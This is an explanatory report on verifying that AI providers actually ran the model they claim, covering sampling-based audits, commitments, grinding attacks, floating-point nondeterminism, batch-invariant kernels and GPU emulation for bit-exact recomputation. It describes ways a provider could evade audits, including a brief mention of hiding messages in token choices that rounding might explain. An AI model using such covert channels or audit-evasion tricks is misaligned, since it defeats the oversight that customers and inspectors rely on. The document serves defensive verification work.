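# Checking whether a deployed AI model ran the computation its provider claims: recomputation, interactive proofs and zero-knowledge proofs

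## What exactly does a provider claim when it serves a model, and how can the claim be false?

Most people and companies that use a large language model send text to a provider, which runs the model on its own computers and sends text back. The customer sees a model's name, a price and a reply, but not the computation, and a cheaper model can often write a reply that reads just as well. Inference means running a trained model, and inference verification is the study of how an outside party can check that a reply came from the model the provider named. That party, the auditor, may be a customer, an independent evaluator, a regulator or an inspector under a treaty.

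Checking a provider's claim requires an exact statement of the computation. The model's name isn't enough, because the same model can give different replies when the hidden prompt, number format or rule for choosing words changes.

### The claim as a formula

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, written *W*, are the billions of numbers set during training. The model uses its weights and the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. A sampling rule then picks one token, usually with some randomness. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that most serving software uses, which adds random noise, scaled by a setting called the temperature, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. A single starting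 number, the sampling seed *r*, determines all of that noise. The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

The provider's claim then fits on one line:

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

The software computes the response *y* from the weights *W*, the input *x* and the seed *r*. *F* stands for the rest of the computation, including the order of the layers, the number format and the sampling rule. Together, *W*, *x*, *r* and *F* determine *y*, apart from small rounding differences between honest runs.

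The input *x* includes the customer's latest message, the earlier turns of the conversation, the markers that separate speakers, and any system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the provider places before the conversation and often keeps hidden. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for models with public weights, therefore requires that the client receive the full sequence of tokens. If the provider added a hidden prefix, its proof would be for a different input, and the client would reject it.

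Generation is slow because the model must produce each token before it can start the next. An auditor who already has the finished reply can run the prompt and reply through the model together in one parallel pass, called prefill. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of ordinary generation, so checking a reply by rerunning the model can take much less computing time than generating it did.

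### Ways to deviate

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the shortcuts that save a provider money. The table sorts them by the part of the formula they change and adds bugs, which don't save money.

| Deviation | What changes |
|---|---|
| A smaller, older or distilled model (one trained to imitate a larger one) | *W*, and usually *F* |
| Coarser quantization: numbers stored in 8 or 4 bits, say, where the provider advertised 16 | *W* and *F* |
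| Skipped layers, or fewer active "experts" in a model that runs only some of its blocks for each token | *F* |
| Draft tokens from a small model, accepted without a check by the large one | *F* |
| Truncated context: the provider drops earlier parts of the conversation | *x* |
| A changed hidden prompt, or a lower setting for how long the model reasons | *x* or *F* |
| A cached reply to the same or a similar request | *y*, which no fresh computation produced |
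| An unnoticed bug | any of them |

A provider can serve something other than the model it advertised without acting in bad faith. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider under heavy load may send requests to a less busy variant of the model to keep the service up.

A provider can also misreport how many tokens the model generated. Some providers hide a model's intermediate reasoning but charge for its tokens. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) consider inflated token counts a worse threat than substitution, because the visible reply shows no trace of them. The formula covers the bill only if *y* includes the hidden reasoning as well as the visible reply.

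### Two incidents

Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K2, and many vendors began to serve it. After complaints about tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to have other software do something, Moonshot sent 4,000 test requests to each vendor and compared the results with those of its own service. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives the results of 15 November 2025. Moonshot measured how well each vendor's copy agreed with the official one about when to call a tool. Because sampling is random, repeated runs of the official service agreed with each other only 84% of the time on average for the K2-0905 version, and Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. Most vendors passed, but Groq scored 69.52% and Nebius 50.60%. Moonshot also measured the share of tool calls in a valid format, which ranged from 71.96% at Together to 100% at several vendors.

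Nobody can tell from a low score alone which term of the formula went wrong. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the genuine K2 weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and got 218 successful tool calls where the official service made more than 1,200. The software had left out the marker that opens the model's turn and garbled some earlier messages, so *x* was wrong. Repairs brought the count to about 1,000 and the agreement score to 83.57%, but only 76% of the tool calls had a valid format. This problem was in *F*, because Moonshot's own service has a filter that stops the model from calling tools the request did not offer, and vLLM had none. Five other entries in Moonshot's table score between 71% and 74% on that measure, and a missing filter could explain those scores even if nobody had substituted a cheaper model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the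 "Chain of Trust"* also attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported to wrong sampling settings.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that arose on the company's own servers in August and September 2025. One was in the sampling step. Before drawing a token, the software narrows the field to the *k* highest-scoring candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find them. On Google's TPU chips, a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, made this method return badly wrong results for certain batch sizes, sometimes dropping the most probable token. Engineers exposed the fault in late August when they removed an earlier workaround that had masked it. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 until 4 September and probably some requests to two other models.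 One of these, Opus 3, kept the faulty code until 12 September.

A separate misconfiguration put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. (Karvonen and colleagues cite the episode as a reason for their work, but describe these two bugs as one.) The third bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different context length. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests when it began on 5 August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. According to Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), the first public account of the causes came on 9 September, five weeks after the routing error began.

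Anthropic had good reason to find these faults and full access to its own machines. It says its evaluations missed them partly because the model often recovers from a single mistake. The same prompt could also succeed once and fail the next time, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the failed conversations. Comparing individual tokens with a correct rerun would have been more likely to catch the sampling bug than a benchmark score was.

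Such a check can also miss problems. In spring 2026 users again complained, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new system prompt instruction to be brief. That instruction was associated with a 3% drop on one evaluation. The model-serving layer worked correctly throughout. An auditor testing it would have passed every response, because the tool had changed the input and the model had processed that input correctly. Whether the provider's claim was false depends on whether it applies to the model's interface or to the product the customer uses.

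### Who the provider is

How strong a check must be depends on the kind of provider it is meant to catch. Anthropic in 2025 was a careless provider, meaning that it intended to run the right computation but did not. Moonshot's vendors were also careless, as far as anyone has shown. A careless provider hides nothing and does not adapt to the audit, but the check must still be sensitive enough to detect an error that may be small or may affect only one request in a hundred.

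A profit-seeking provider deviates to save money or charge more, and only as far as this is profitable. There is evidence that providers act on this incentive. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, in use across 187 academic papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints at three of these services, and 11 failed a test that identifies a model by its characteristic answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers stress that the identification is probabilistic, and it does not establish what the operators intended, but a gap that large is hard to explain by rounding in the computation.

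Guo and colleagues design their method for this provider, which they assume cheats on at least 10% of requests, never uses more computation than honest service would, and cannot tell an auditor's request from a customer's. The method depends heavily on the last assumption. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model, and another that mixes genuine and substitute replies to make the substitution harder to detect statistically. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers a provider that tries to imitate the genuine model's answers on any short test question.

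A provider determined to deceive may want to alter one particular reply, and it will accept the expense of running the full model before changing a sentence. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives the example of a provider that edits responses to steer a client's later decisions. Making cheating as expensive as honest computation does not deter such a provider, and checking a random sample of replies can miss the alteration if it is rare enough. Papers that promise security against a "malicious" provider do not always cover this case. Song allows the provider any tactic, including discarding and retrying proofs until one passes, but expressly excludes small changes to the output after the provider has run the full computation.

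### What the auditor holds

To rerun the model, an auditor needs the weights, which anyone can get for Kimi K2, and the full *x*. Reproducing the provider's random choices also requires *r*. In *Sable*, the client supplies a fresh random number that fixes the seed, which also stops the provider from trying seeds until it likes the result.

The weights of a closed model are the provider's most valuable secret. An auditor may still have trusted access to them, meaning it can have the model rerun on a machine whose results it trusts, without taking a copy of the weights. The machine might be in the provider's building but under the auditor's control, or it might use trusted hardware, which is chips that attest to the software they run.

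Most customers can only send requests to a model and receive replies through an API. *One Token Is Enough* assumes an auditor with the same access, who sees no weights or logits and gets a few hundred tokens of output per audit. Such an auditor can compare the statistics of the replies with those of a copy that it trusts, or ask the provider for a proof. *NanoZK* (2026) is designed to let a regulator or a hired compliance firm check a proof about the model's weights without seeing them.

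### What a check promises

A proof about unseen weights needs a commitment, which is a short published value that fixes a piece of data. Guo and colleagues give a standard construction, *c* = Hash(*m* ‖ *s*), which joins the data *m* to a random string *s* and hashes the result to a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint, and the random string keeps outsiders from testing guesses about *m*. A provider that commits to *W* before it starts serving cannot later swap the weights and pass the new ones off as the old. But it could have committed to the wrong weights in the first place. Anyone can rule that out for an open model by recomputing the value from the published files. If the model is closed, somebody has to establish separately which model the commitment belongs to.

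How far an auditor can rely on a check depends on its completeness and its soundness error. A check is complete if an honest provider passes, either always or with a stated probability. The soundness error is the highest probability that a false claim passes. The definition must also state what counts as false. Guo and colleagues call a provider α-dishonest if it deviates on at least a share α of requests, so a check that is sound for α = 10% is not guaranteed to catch a provider that cheats on 2%.

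Where honest results vary, reducing one error rate tends to raise the other. If Moonshot had set its pass mark at 90%, its own service would have failed. Cryptographic proofs can make both error rates very small. Song aims for a soundness error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, and wants honest providers to be unable to produce a proof for at most one response in 2²⁰, about one in a million. A service that answers a billion requests a day could meet the second target and still fail to prove about 950 honest responses daily.

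In recomputation, the auditor or someone it trusts reruns the claimed model on the same input and compares the results. In an interactive proof, the auditor sends the provider random challenges about the computation and checks the answers, which takes far less work than rerunning the model. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the auditor that the claim is true and reveals nothing else, so the weights can stay secret.

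## How many responses must be checked to catch a provider that cheats?

Proving a response can take far more computation than producing it, so most audit schemes rely on spot checks. The method comes from cloud storage, where a customer wants to know whether a company still holds a large file without downloading all of it. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues had the customer ask for proof of a few hundred randomly chosen blocks. The same sampling arithmetic applies to a language model's responses.

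### The detection formula

Suppose that a share *f* of a provider's responses is false, that the auditor checks *k* responses picked at random, and that each check gives the right answer. One check lands on an honest response with probability 1 − *f*, and all *k* do so with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The auditor therefore finds at least one false response with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If a provider cheats on a fraction *f* of its responses, an auditor must check *k* ≥ ln ε / ln(1 − *f*) randomly chosen responses to keep the chance of missing the cheating at or below ε. When *f* is small, that is about 3/*f* checks for 95% confidence and 4.6/*f* for 99%.

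| Share of responses that are false | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% | Checks for 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 132 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| One in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 138,149 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 13.8 million |

Cheating that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many random checks to find, but cutting the chance of missing it from 1% to one in a million only triples the number of checks. For example, Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests when it began and 16% in the worst hour. For a 99% chance of hitting an affected response, an auditor would have needed 574 random checks at the initial rate and 27 in the worst hour.

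A provider that falsifies at least 1% of its responses has less than a 1% chance of passing all 459 checks. This doesn't mean that a provider that passes is honest with probability 99%.

The simple formula does not include total traffic. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which describes a system for auditing fine-tuning, gives the exact probability of catching at least one false item when the auditor never picks the same item twice. It is 1 − C(*N* − *b*, *k*)/C(*N*, *k*), where *N* is the number of items, *b* is the number of false ones and C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *N*. If 1% of responses are false, 99% confidence takes 368 checks out of 1,000 responses, 448 out of 10,000 and 459 out of a billion. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proves that the chance of detection without repeats is never lower than the simple formula predicts, so an auditor that uses the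 simple formula will not check too few responses.

### Checks that make mistakes

A real check sometimes passes a false response and sometimes fails an honest one. Let *m* be the miss rate, the probability that a false response passes, and *a* the false alarm rate, the probability that an honest response fails. A random check then exposes a false response with probability *f*(1 − *m*), and the formula becomes

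*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *m*))ᵏ

More checks can make up for a high miss rate. Guo and colleagues give the example of a method that catches only 1% of false responses and a provider that cheats on 10% of requests. Each check has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the provider, so about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

If checks can raise false alarms, running more of them makes an honest provider more likely to fail at least one. With *k* checks, that probability is 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ, where *a* is the false alarm rate per check. If *a* is 1%, an honest provider has a 99% chance of failing at least one of 459 checks, which is the same as the chance that 459 perfect checks would catch a provider that cheats on 1% of responses. The honest provider's chance is still 37% when *a* is 0.1%, and it drops to about 0.5% only when *a* is 0.001%.

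Even a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 is far too high for finding rare cheating. Over 4.6 million checks, it produces about 46 false alarms, while a provider that falsifies one response in a million triggers four or five true alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm across those checks below 1%, the check would have to fail fewer than one honest response in 460 million.

Guo and colleagues propose checking 3,000 requests a day and rejecting the provider only if more than three fail. If at most one in 100,000 honest responses fails the check, this rule rejects an honest provider on fewer than one day in ten million. The dishonest provider in the example averages three failures a day, so the rule rejects it on about 35% of days. If the days are independent, its chance of going a month without being rejected is about two in a million.

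Counting failures works less well when cheating is much rarer than false alarms. To detect one false response in a million when ten in a million honest responses also fail the check, the auditor must distinguish 11 failures per million from 10. That takes roughly 230 million checks for a 1% risk of accusing an honest provider and a 1% risk of missing a cheating one, fifty times as many as with a perfect check. The auditor must also know the false alarm rate exactly.

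Auditors rarely know the false alarm rate that well. Guo and colleagues tested thousands of requests and no honest one failed, so they estimated the rate of one in 100,000 by fitting a statistical model to the most extreme honest results. Without such a model, 3,000 honest passes rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above one in 1,000, and ruling out rates above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 passes. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest using a fitted model for very low false alarm rates. They found that when they counted several kinds of GPU and serving software as honest, their token-based test was sometimes poor at detecting the smallest deviations, such as a temperature setting that was off by 0.1. The calculations above also treat false alarms as independent, but a software update that slightly shifts the results on every server could cause many at once.

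### Commit first, then draw the sample

The provider must fix its responses before it can know which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise it can run the advertised model for those and cheat on the rest. Xia and colleagues describe a procedure for training records that would suit a log of responses equally well:

1. The provider makes a commitment to each record and combines the commitments in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value, the root, changes if any record changes.
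2. The provider hands over the root, and the auditor acknowledges it.
3. The auditor waits for the next random number from a public beacon, a service that publishes such numbers at regular intervals.
4. The auditor hashes that number together with the provider's commitment, and the result determines the sample.
5. The provider opens the chosen records, and the auditor checks that they match the commitments and reruns the computation.

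The prototype that Xia and colleagues tested draws its random numbers locally instead of from a beacon. Only the random number has to stay unpredictable. The auditor can publish its selection rule in advance, because the bound in *TensorCommitments* holds even if the provider knows the rule and chooses its false records accordingly.

In Guo and colleagues' scheme, the auditor needs no shared log because it poses as a customer, and the provider sends a commitment to the underlying logits with every reply. The auditor then reveals itself and asks for a proof. Its own requests are the random sample, so the provider must not be able to recognise them.

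A missing answer must count as a failed check. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, a system that proves randomly chosen parts of a response, note that a provider may refuse to answer once it has seen an unfavourable sample. Suppose an auditor makes 459 checks and excuses up to five lost records. A provider that falsifies 1% of its responses can then claim to have lost the false ones in the sample, and it escapes about 69% of the time. Ateniese and colleagues count a storage server's failure to answer as lost data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Honest servers also lose data, so counting missing answers as failures raises the false alarm rate, and an auditor must allow for this when it sets the number of failures it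 will accept.

### Grinding

In many proof systems, the provider computes the random sample itself by hashing its own commitment (the Fiat–Shamir transform), so no live challenge is needed and anyone can repeat the calculation later. The provider can't choose the hash, but it can cheat by grinding, which means repeatedly changing a random string in the commitment until the resulting sample contains nothing false.

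If one try succeeds with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ, then at least one of *Q* tries succeeds with probability at most *Q* times that. The auditor therefore needs

*Q*(1 − *f*)ᵏ ≤ ε, or *k* ≥ ln(*Q*/ε) / −ln(1 − *f*)

Lim and Yong measured how easy the attack is. They divided a run of GPT-2, a small early language model, into parts and falsified two of the 25 parts that could be checked. Ten random checks should catch this 65% of the time. When the attacker could recommit, it escaped detection after three tries on average and needed at most 16 in 200 trials. Each try took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. At that speed, a provider that cheats on 1% of its responses and faces 459 checks would need about 100 tries, which would take just over a second.

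The defence is practical because *k* grows only with the logarithm of *Q*. Song sets *Q* at 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion, to cover every retried or abandoned proof in a service's lifetime. For *f* = 1% and 99% confidence, that raises the number of checks from 459 to 4,873. For a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, Song's own system, which samples parts of one response, needs 105 samples of each kind when half of the parts are bad and 691 when a tenth are. A proof with several rounds of challenges needs the same margin in every round, because a provider that passes one round by luck can use its remaining tries on a later one.

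Taking the challenge from an outside source prevents these retries, provided that the auditor accepts only one commitment for each request or log. Lim and Yong describe three ways a provider can get more tries. It can register many commitments before the beacon number appears and present the luckiest one afterwards, choose which past beacon number to use, or restart a request under a new identifier.

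### Rare cheating and missing records

Sampling works best against a provider that cheats often and can be penalized. Under Lim and Yong's condition for deterrence, the chance of being caught times the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. If an auditor checks 459 out of a billion responses, the penalty for a single false response must exceed about 2.2 million times what the provider gains from it. A penalty of $2,200 would be enough for a provider that saves a tenth of a cent by using a cheaper model, but if one false response is worth $1 million, the penalty would have to be about $2.2 trillion.

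Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, design random checks for decentralised networks so that honesty is the best strategy for every rational participant. *Trusting What You Cannot See* adds that one detection destroys trust permanently, so the deterrent is stronger than the probability of being caught in a single round suggests. This is plausible for a company that depends on repeat customers, but less so for a provider that values one deception more than its reputation, or that can dismiss a failed check as a false alarm.

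An auditor can save time by sampling more heavily where it expects cheating, but a wrong guess makes the audit longer. Xia and colleagues ranked training steps by how unusual they looked in the provider's own records and sampled the most unusual more heavily. Compared with uniform sampling at the same 90% target, this cut the audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of altered learning rate. But skipped training steps seldom looked unusual, and in one case where none of them fell in the heavily sampled group, the audit took 38% longer than with uniform sampling.

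Sampling gives little protection when the one false response is important but nobody can identify it in advance. If exactly one response in a million is false, the auditor must check 990,000 of them for a 99% chance of finding it, and an auditor that tolerates three failures would excuse it anyway. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar problem with training records, where a forger can join pieces of different runs and leave discrepancies only at the joins. Because random sampling would probably miss these discrepancies, they favour testing every segment with tests that take little compute. Doing the same for responses would require a test that takes little compute and has an extremely low false alarm rate.

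A better remedy exists for stored files, where Ateniese and colleagues add spare blocks so that the owner can repair small damage. Only large damage then destroys any data, and spot checks find large damage easily. Separate responses contain no such redundancy, and changing a sentence in one leaves no trace in the others.

The sample also comes from the provider's log, so it can't include a response that the provider never recorded. Customers could find some omissions by asking for proof that the responses they received are in the log. But if the provider runs a model only for itself, nobody outside has responses to check. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task from checking declared work. That search requires evidence from outside the log, such as records of the data centre's traffic or power use.

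## Why does an honest rerun give different numbers, and can it be made exact?

Two honest runs of the same model on the same input can give slightly different numbers, which can cause false alarms in an audit. Most of these differences come from rounding.

### Rounding and the order of additions

A computer stores most of a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The hardware rounds the result of each addition to fit. In the common 32-bit format, the numbers it can store near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸ again. The order of a sum can therefore change its value:

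(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition is not associative. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example in which adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

Language models usually store their values in even shorter formats, such as bfloat16, which has only 8 significant bits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. GPUs typically keep a running total in 32 bits and round it to 16 when they store it. A single number inside a model is often the sum of thousands of products, and the next layer uses it in thousands of other products.

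### What changes the order

A GPU that repeats the same work usually gets exactly the same result. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, and the results agreed to the last bit. On a real server, though, the other work processed alongside a request changes from one run to the next.

The main cause is changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Batch size depends on how many customers are using the service. The serving software chooses a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, partly based on that size. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can compute whole sums. With a small batch, that would leave many cores idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces, add them up on separate cores and combine the results. The same request can therefore produce different numbers at busy and quiet times.

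The order of additions also depends on whether the model is reading text or generating it. In an example from *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), software handling a 100-token prompt and a 50-token reply groups the additions differently than if it had processed all 150 tokens in one prefill pass. This affects any auditor who uses prefill to save time. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) generated text with a small Llama model on vLLM and then ran the same text through prefill. The logits matched exactly in only 53 of 384 comparisons.

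Different types of GPU also add in different orders. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied two lists of four numbers whose exact product is about 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0. They also found that the A100's generation of chips adds 16 products in two stages, while the next generation of data-centre chips adds all 16 at once.

Large models run on several GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every sum and the GPUs then add their parts, so using eight GPUs instead of four changes how the additions are grouped. Placing whole layers on different GPUs doesn't change the grouping, because each GPU only passes finished results to the next.

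### From a rounding error to a different reply

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router scores the model's blocks, called experts, and runs only the few with the highest scores for each token. If two experts are nearly tied for the last slot, a tiny rounding difference can change which one runs, so different weights process the token.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), using answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. They generated the answers with serving software and recomputed them with training software. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens went through a different expert in at least one layer. Measured by KL divergence, the two programs' token probabilities differed 2.4 times as much as they did for a model without experts. Most of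 the excess disappeared when the training software reused the serving software's choice of experts. Two copies of the same serving software would probably disagree less than these two programs did.

Some of these models also limit how many tokens each expert can process. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a token's expert can then depend on other customers' requests. The same input can therefore produce a different response when those requests change, even without any rounding differences.

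Rounding changes the reply only when two candidate tokens are almost tied. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, where sampling adds no randomness. The model produced 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

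After one token changes, the model is continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512-token replies one at a time and then repeated the requests on a busy server. The two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually diverged again almost immediately. The meaning changes less often than the wording. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33.

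An auditor can keep one mismatched token from affecting later comparisons by feeding the provider's own tokens into the rerun and checking each position separately. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly under this method when the sampling seed was shared.

### Batch-invariant kernels

A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives a request exactly the same result, bit for bit, regardless of what else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three operations in a language model that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which each token draws on earlier ones).

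The matrix multiplication kernel uses one fixed arrangement for every batch size and never splits a sum. Attention over a long text is too slow without splitting the sums, so the attention kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. For 1,000 earlier tokens, it always uses three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas an ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 at one time and two of 500 at another. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

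A test that took 26 seconds on standard vLLM took 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels. Some improvement cut that to 42 seconds, which was still about 62% slower than standard. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, another open-source serving program, and recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging. Gond and colleagues found a larger slowdown in January 2026. With 11 requests running at once, SGLang's output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415 when one of them needed a deterministic reply, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

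The deterministic modes are still slow. When Xin and colleagues tested both programs on four H100 GPUs in November 2026, these modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard ones, though the highest figures came from overloaded servers.

Much of this slowdown is avoidable. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that with these kernels the batch affects the result only by changing which one the software chooses. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice before serving begins and takes 4% to 17% longer per token than standard software. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch constant and reports a slowdown of 5.4% to 6.9%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of large open-weight models that uses batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving, with an overhead it calls minimal. Its developers had to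 replace NVIDIA's standard matrix library, which is not batch-invariant, and write two attention kernels, for different loads, that add numbers in the same order.

The standard modes do not always give exact results either. Qin and colleagues tested recent versions of both programs with two attention kernels each. On a Llama model, three of the four combinations matched in every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four gave some different logits in every kind of test, and one of vLLM's matched in only 5 of 384 comparisons between generation and prefill. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, describes the feature as beta and does not list Gemma 3 among the tested models. Qin and colleagues wrote their own engine with a machine-checked proof that batching and caching cannot change the logits. It passed all 5,488 comparisons and was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but slower than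 vLLM without that mode.

Even a perfect batch-invariant system repeats its results only on the same setup. Xin and colleagues guarantee a match within one deployment, with the same type and number of GPUs and the same settings. An auditor with different hardware will get different numbers.

### Repeating the provider's rounding

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that an auditor can often get an exact match from ordinary serving software. The paper is about treaty inspections, where a provider may cheat if it expects not to be caught. If the check accepts approximate matches, such a provider could hide messages in token choices that rounding might explain, or add unreported requests to a batch.

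Cankaya's approach depends on the difference between deterministic and batch-invariant software. Software is deterministic if it gives the same result every time under exactly the same conditions. It is batch-invariant if a request's result also stays the same when the rest of the batch changes. Ordinary serving software is usually deterministic but not batch-invariant, so an auditor who knows the original conditions can repeat the additions in their original order.

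To test this, Cankaya ran unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used model library, on rented NVIDIA GPUs. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long, and the models included versions of Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. When the conditions were the same, repeated runs almost always agreed to the last bit, even on different physical cards of the same type. The provider would have to record five things:

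1. The exact type of GPU.
2. The weights, in the number format the provider actually used.
3. How the provider split the model across GPUs, for prefill and for generation.
4. The version of every piece of software, including any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at every step.

Only the batch size changes constantly, and logging it takes one whole number per step. If the server processes prompts and generates replies in the same step, the log must also include each request's stage and length. The auditor also needs the sampling settings and seed, which Cankaya treats separately. The provider can store a hash of one set of internal values from the end of the computation. Almost any earlier difference would change that hash, so the audit becomes pass or fail.

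In these experiments, the result depended on the number of other requests in the batch but not on their content. An auditor should therefore be able to recreate a batch with filler text, although it would have to compute the whole batch. It would also have to repeat the generation step by step, because the faster prefill pass adds numbers in a different order.

### Imitating one chip on another

An auditor may not have the provider's type of GPU. Cankaya's emulator runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of what a given GPU would compute, including attention and whole models. Badash and colleagues had already simulated a GPU's matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor, reproducing 100,000 random products of small matrices exactly, but they left attention and whole models for later work.

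The emulator has to imitate both the hardware and the software. An A100 adds products in groups of eight. It lines them up with the largest value in the group, cuts off the digits outside a fixed window and adds the rest as whole numbers. GPUs also use built-in approximations for functions such as exponentials, and Cankaya recorded the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table. For matrix multiplication, the emulator needs a catalogue of the kernels that NVIDIA's library selects for each matrix size.

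Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a small model without experts. It exactly reproduced the output of one of the two main parts of a layer on four types of GPU (A100, H100, L40 and L40S) when they ran NVIDIA's open-source kernels. In a 4,000-token test of the other part, attention, it matched all 71 million values. Cankaya also reports an exact match for a pass through all 36 layers, but only for the A100.

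Some things failed:

- On the H100, NVIDIA's library sometimes uses secret kernels for short texts. In one operation on 100 tokens, 37.9% of the emulator's values were wrong, usually in the last digit or two.
- A few kernels for models with 4-bit weights add numbers in whatever order the cores happen to finish. Repeated runs then differ even under identical conditions, and no log can fix that. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the only model in the main tests with this problem. Another kernel for the same number format can avoid it, as Cankaya showed with a Qwen model.
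- An update from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%. An auditor must therefore keep old software for as long as it may want to check old responses.

The emulator does not yet handle mixtures of experts, which include most frontier models. Cankaya read the code of one such model and found no operation that the emulator lacks, but has not tested this. Real models of this kind gave exactly the same results when rerun on the GPUs themselves, with contexts of about 120,000 tokens. The work does not cover training or chips from other manufacturers. The tests also kept the batch fixed, whereas on a busy server it can change with every token.

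Emulation is slow, so this approach relies on spot checks. Cankaya considers a daily sample of 50 batches of 64 requests each, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The raw arithmetic would occupy about three server processors, and Cankaya guesses that emulation would require at least ten times as many.

By the usual detection formula, an auditor who checks these 3,200 requests has a 96% chance of catching a provider that falsifies 0.1% of its responses, if the false ones are spread evenly across batches. If they fill whole batches, for example because one server runs the wrong model, the auditor has in effect drawn 50 samples, and the chance is only about 5%. Drawing single requests from 3,200 different batches would avoid this problem but could mean recomputing many more batches.

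### Tolerate, remove or reproduce

An auditor can tolerate the noise by accepting any result close enough to its own. This requires the least of the provider, which keeps its servers as they are and only has to disclose the model, the settings and, for the strictest comparison, the sampling seed. The auditor must choose the margin, and a provider can hide small deviations within it. Cankaya measured what an auditor with an H100 could tell, without emulation, about work done on an A100. A different method of 4-bit quantization was detectable because it produced a difference more than 20 times the normal one between the two chips. A change in batch size or in the number of GPUs that shared the work could not be distinguished from the noise, so the auditor would also miss unreported requests in a batch.

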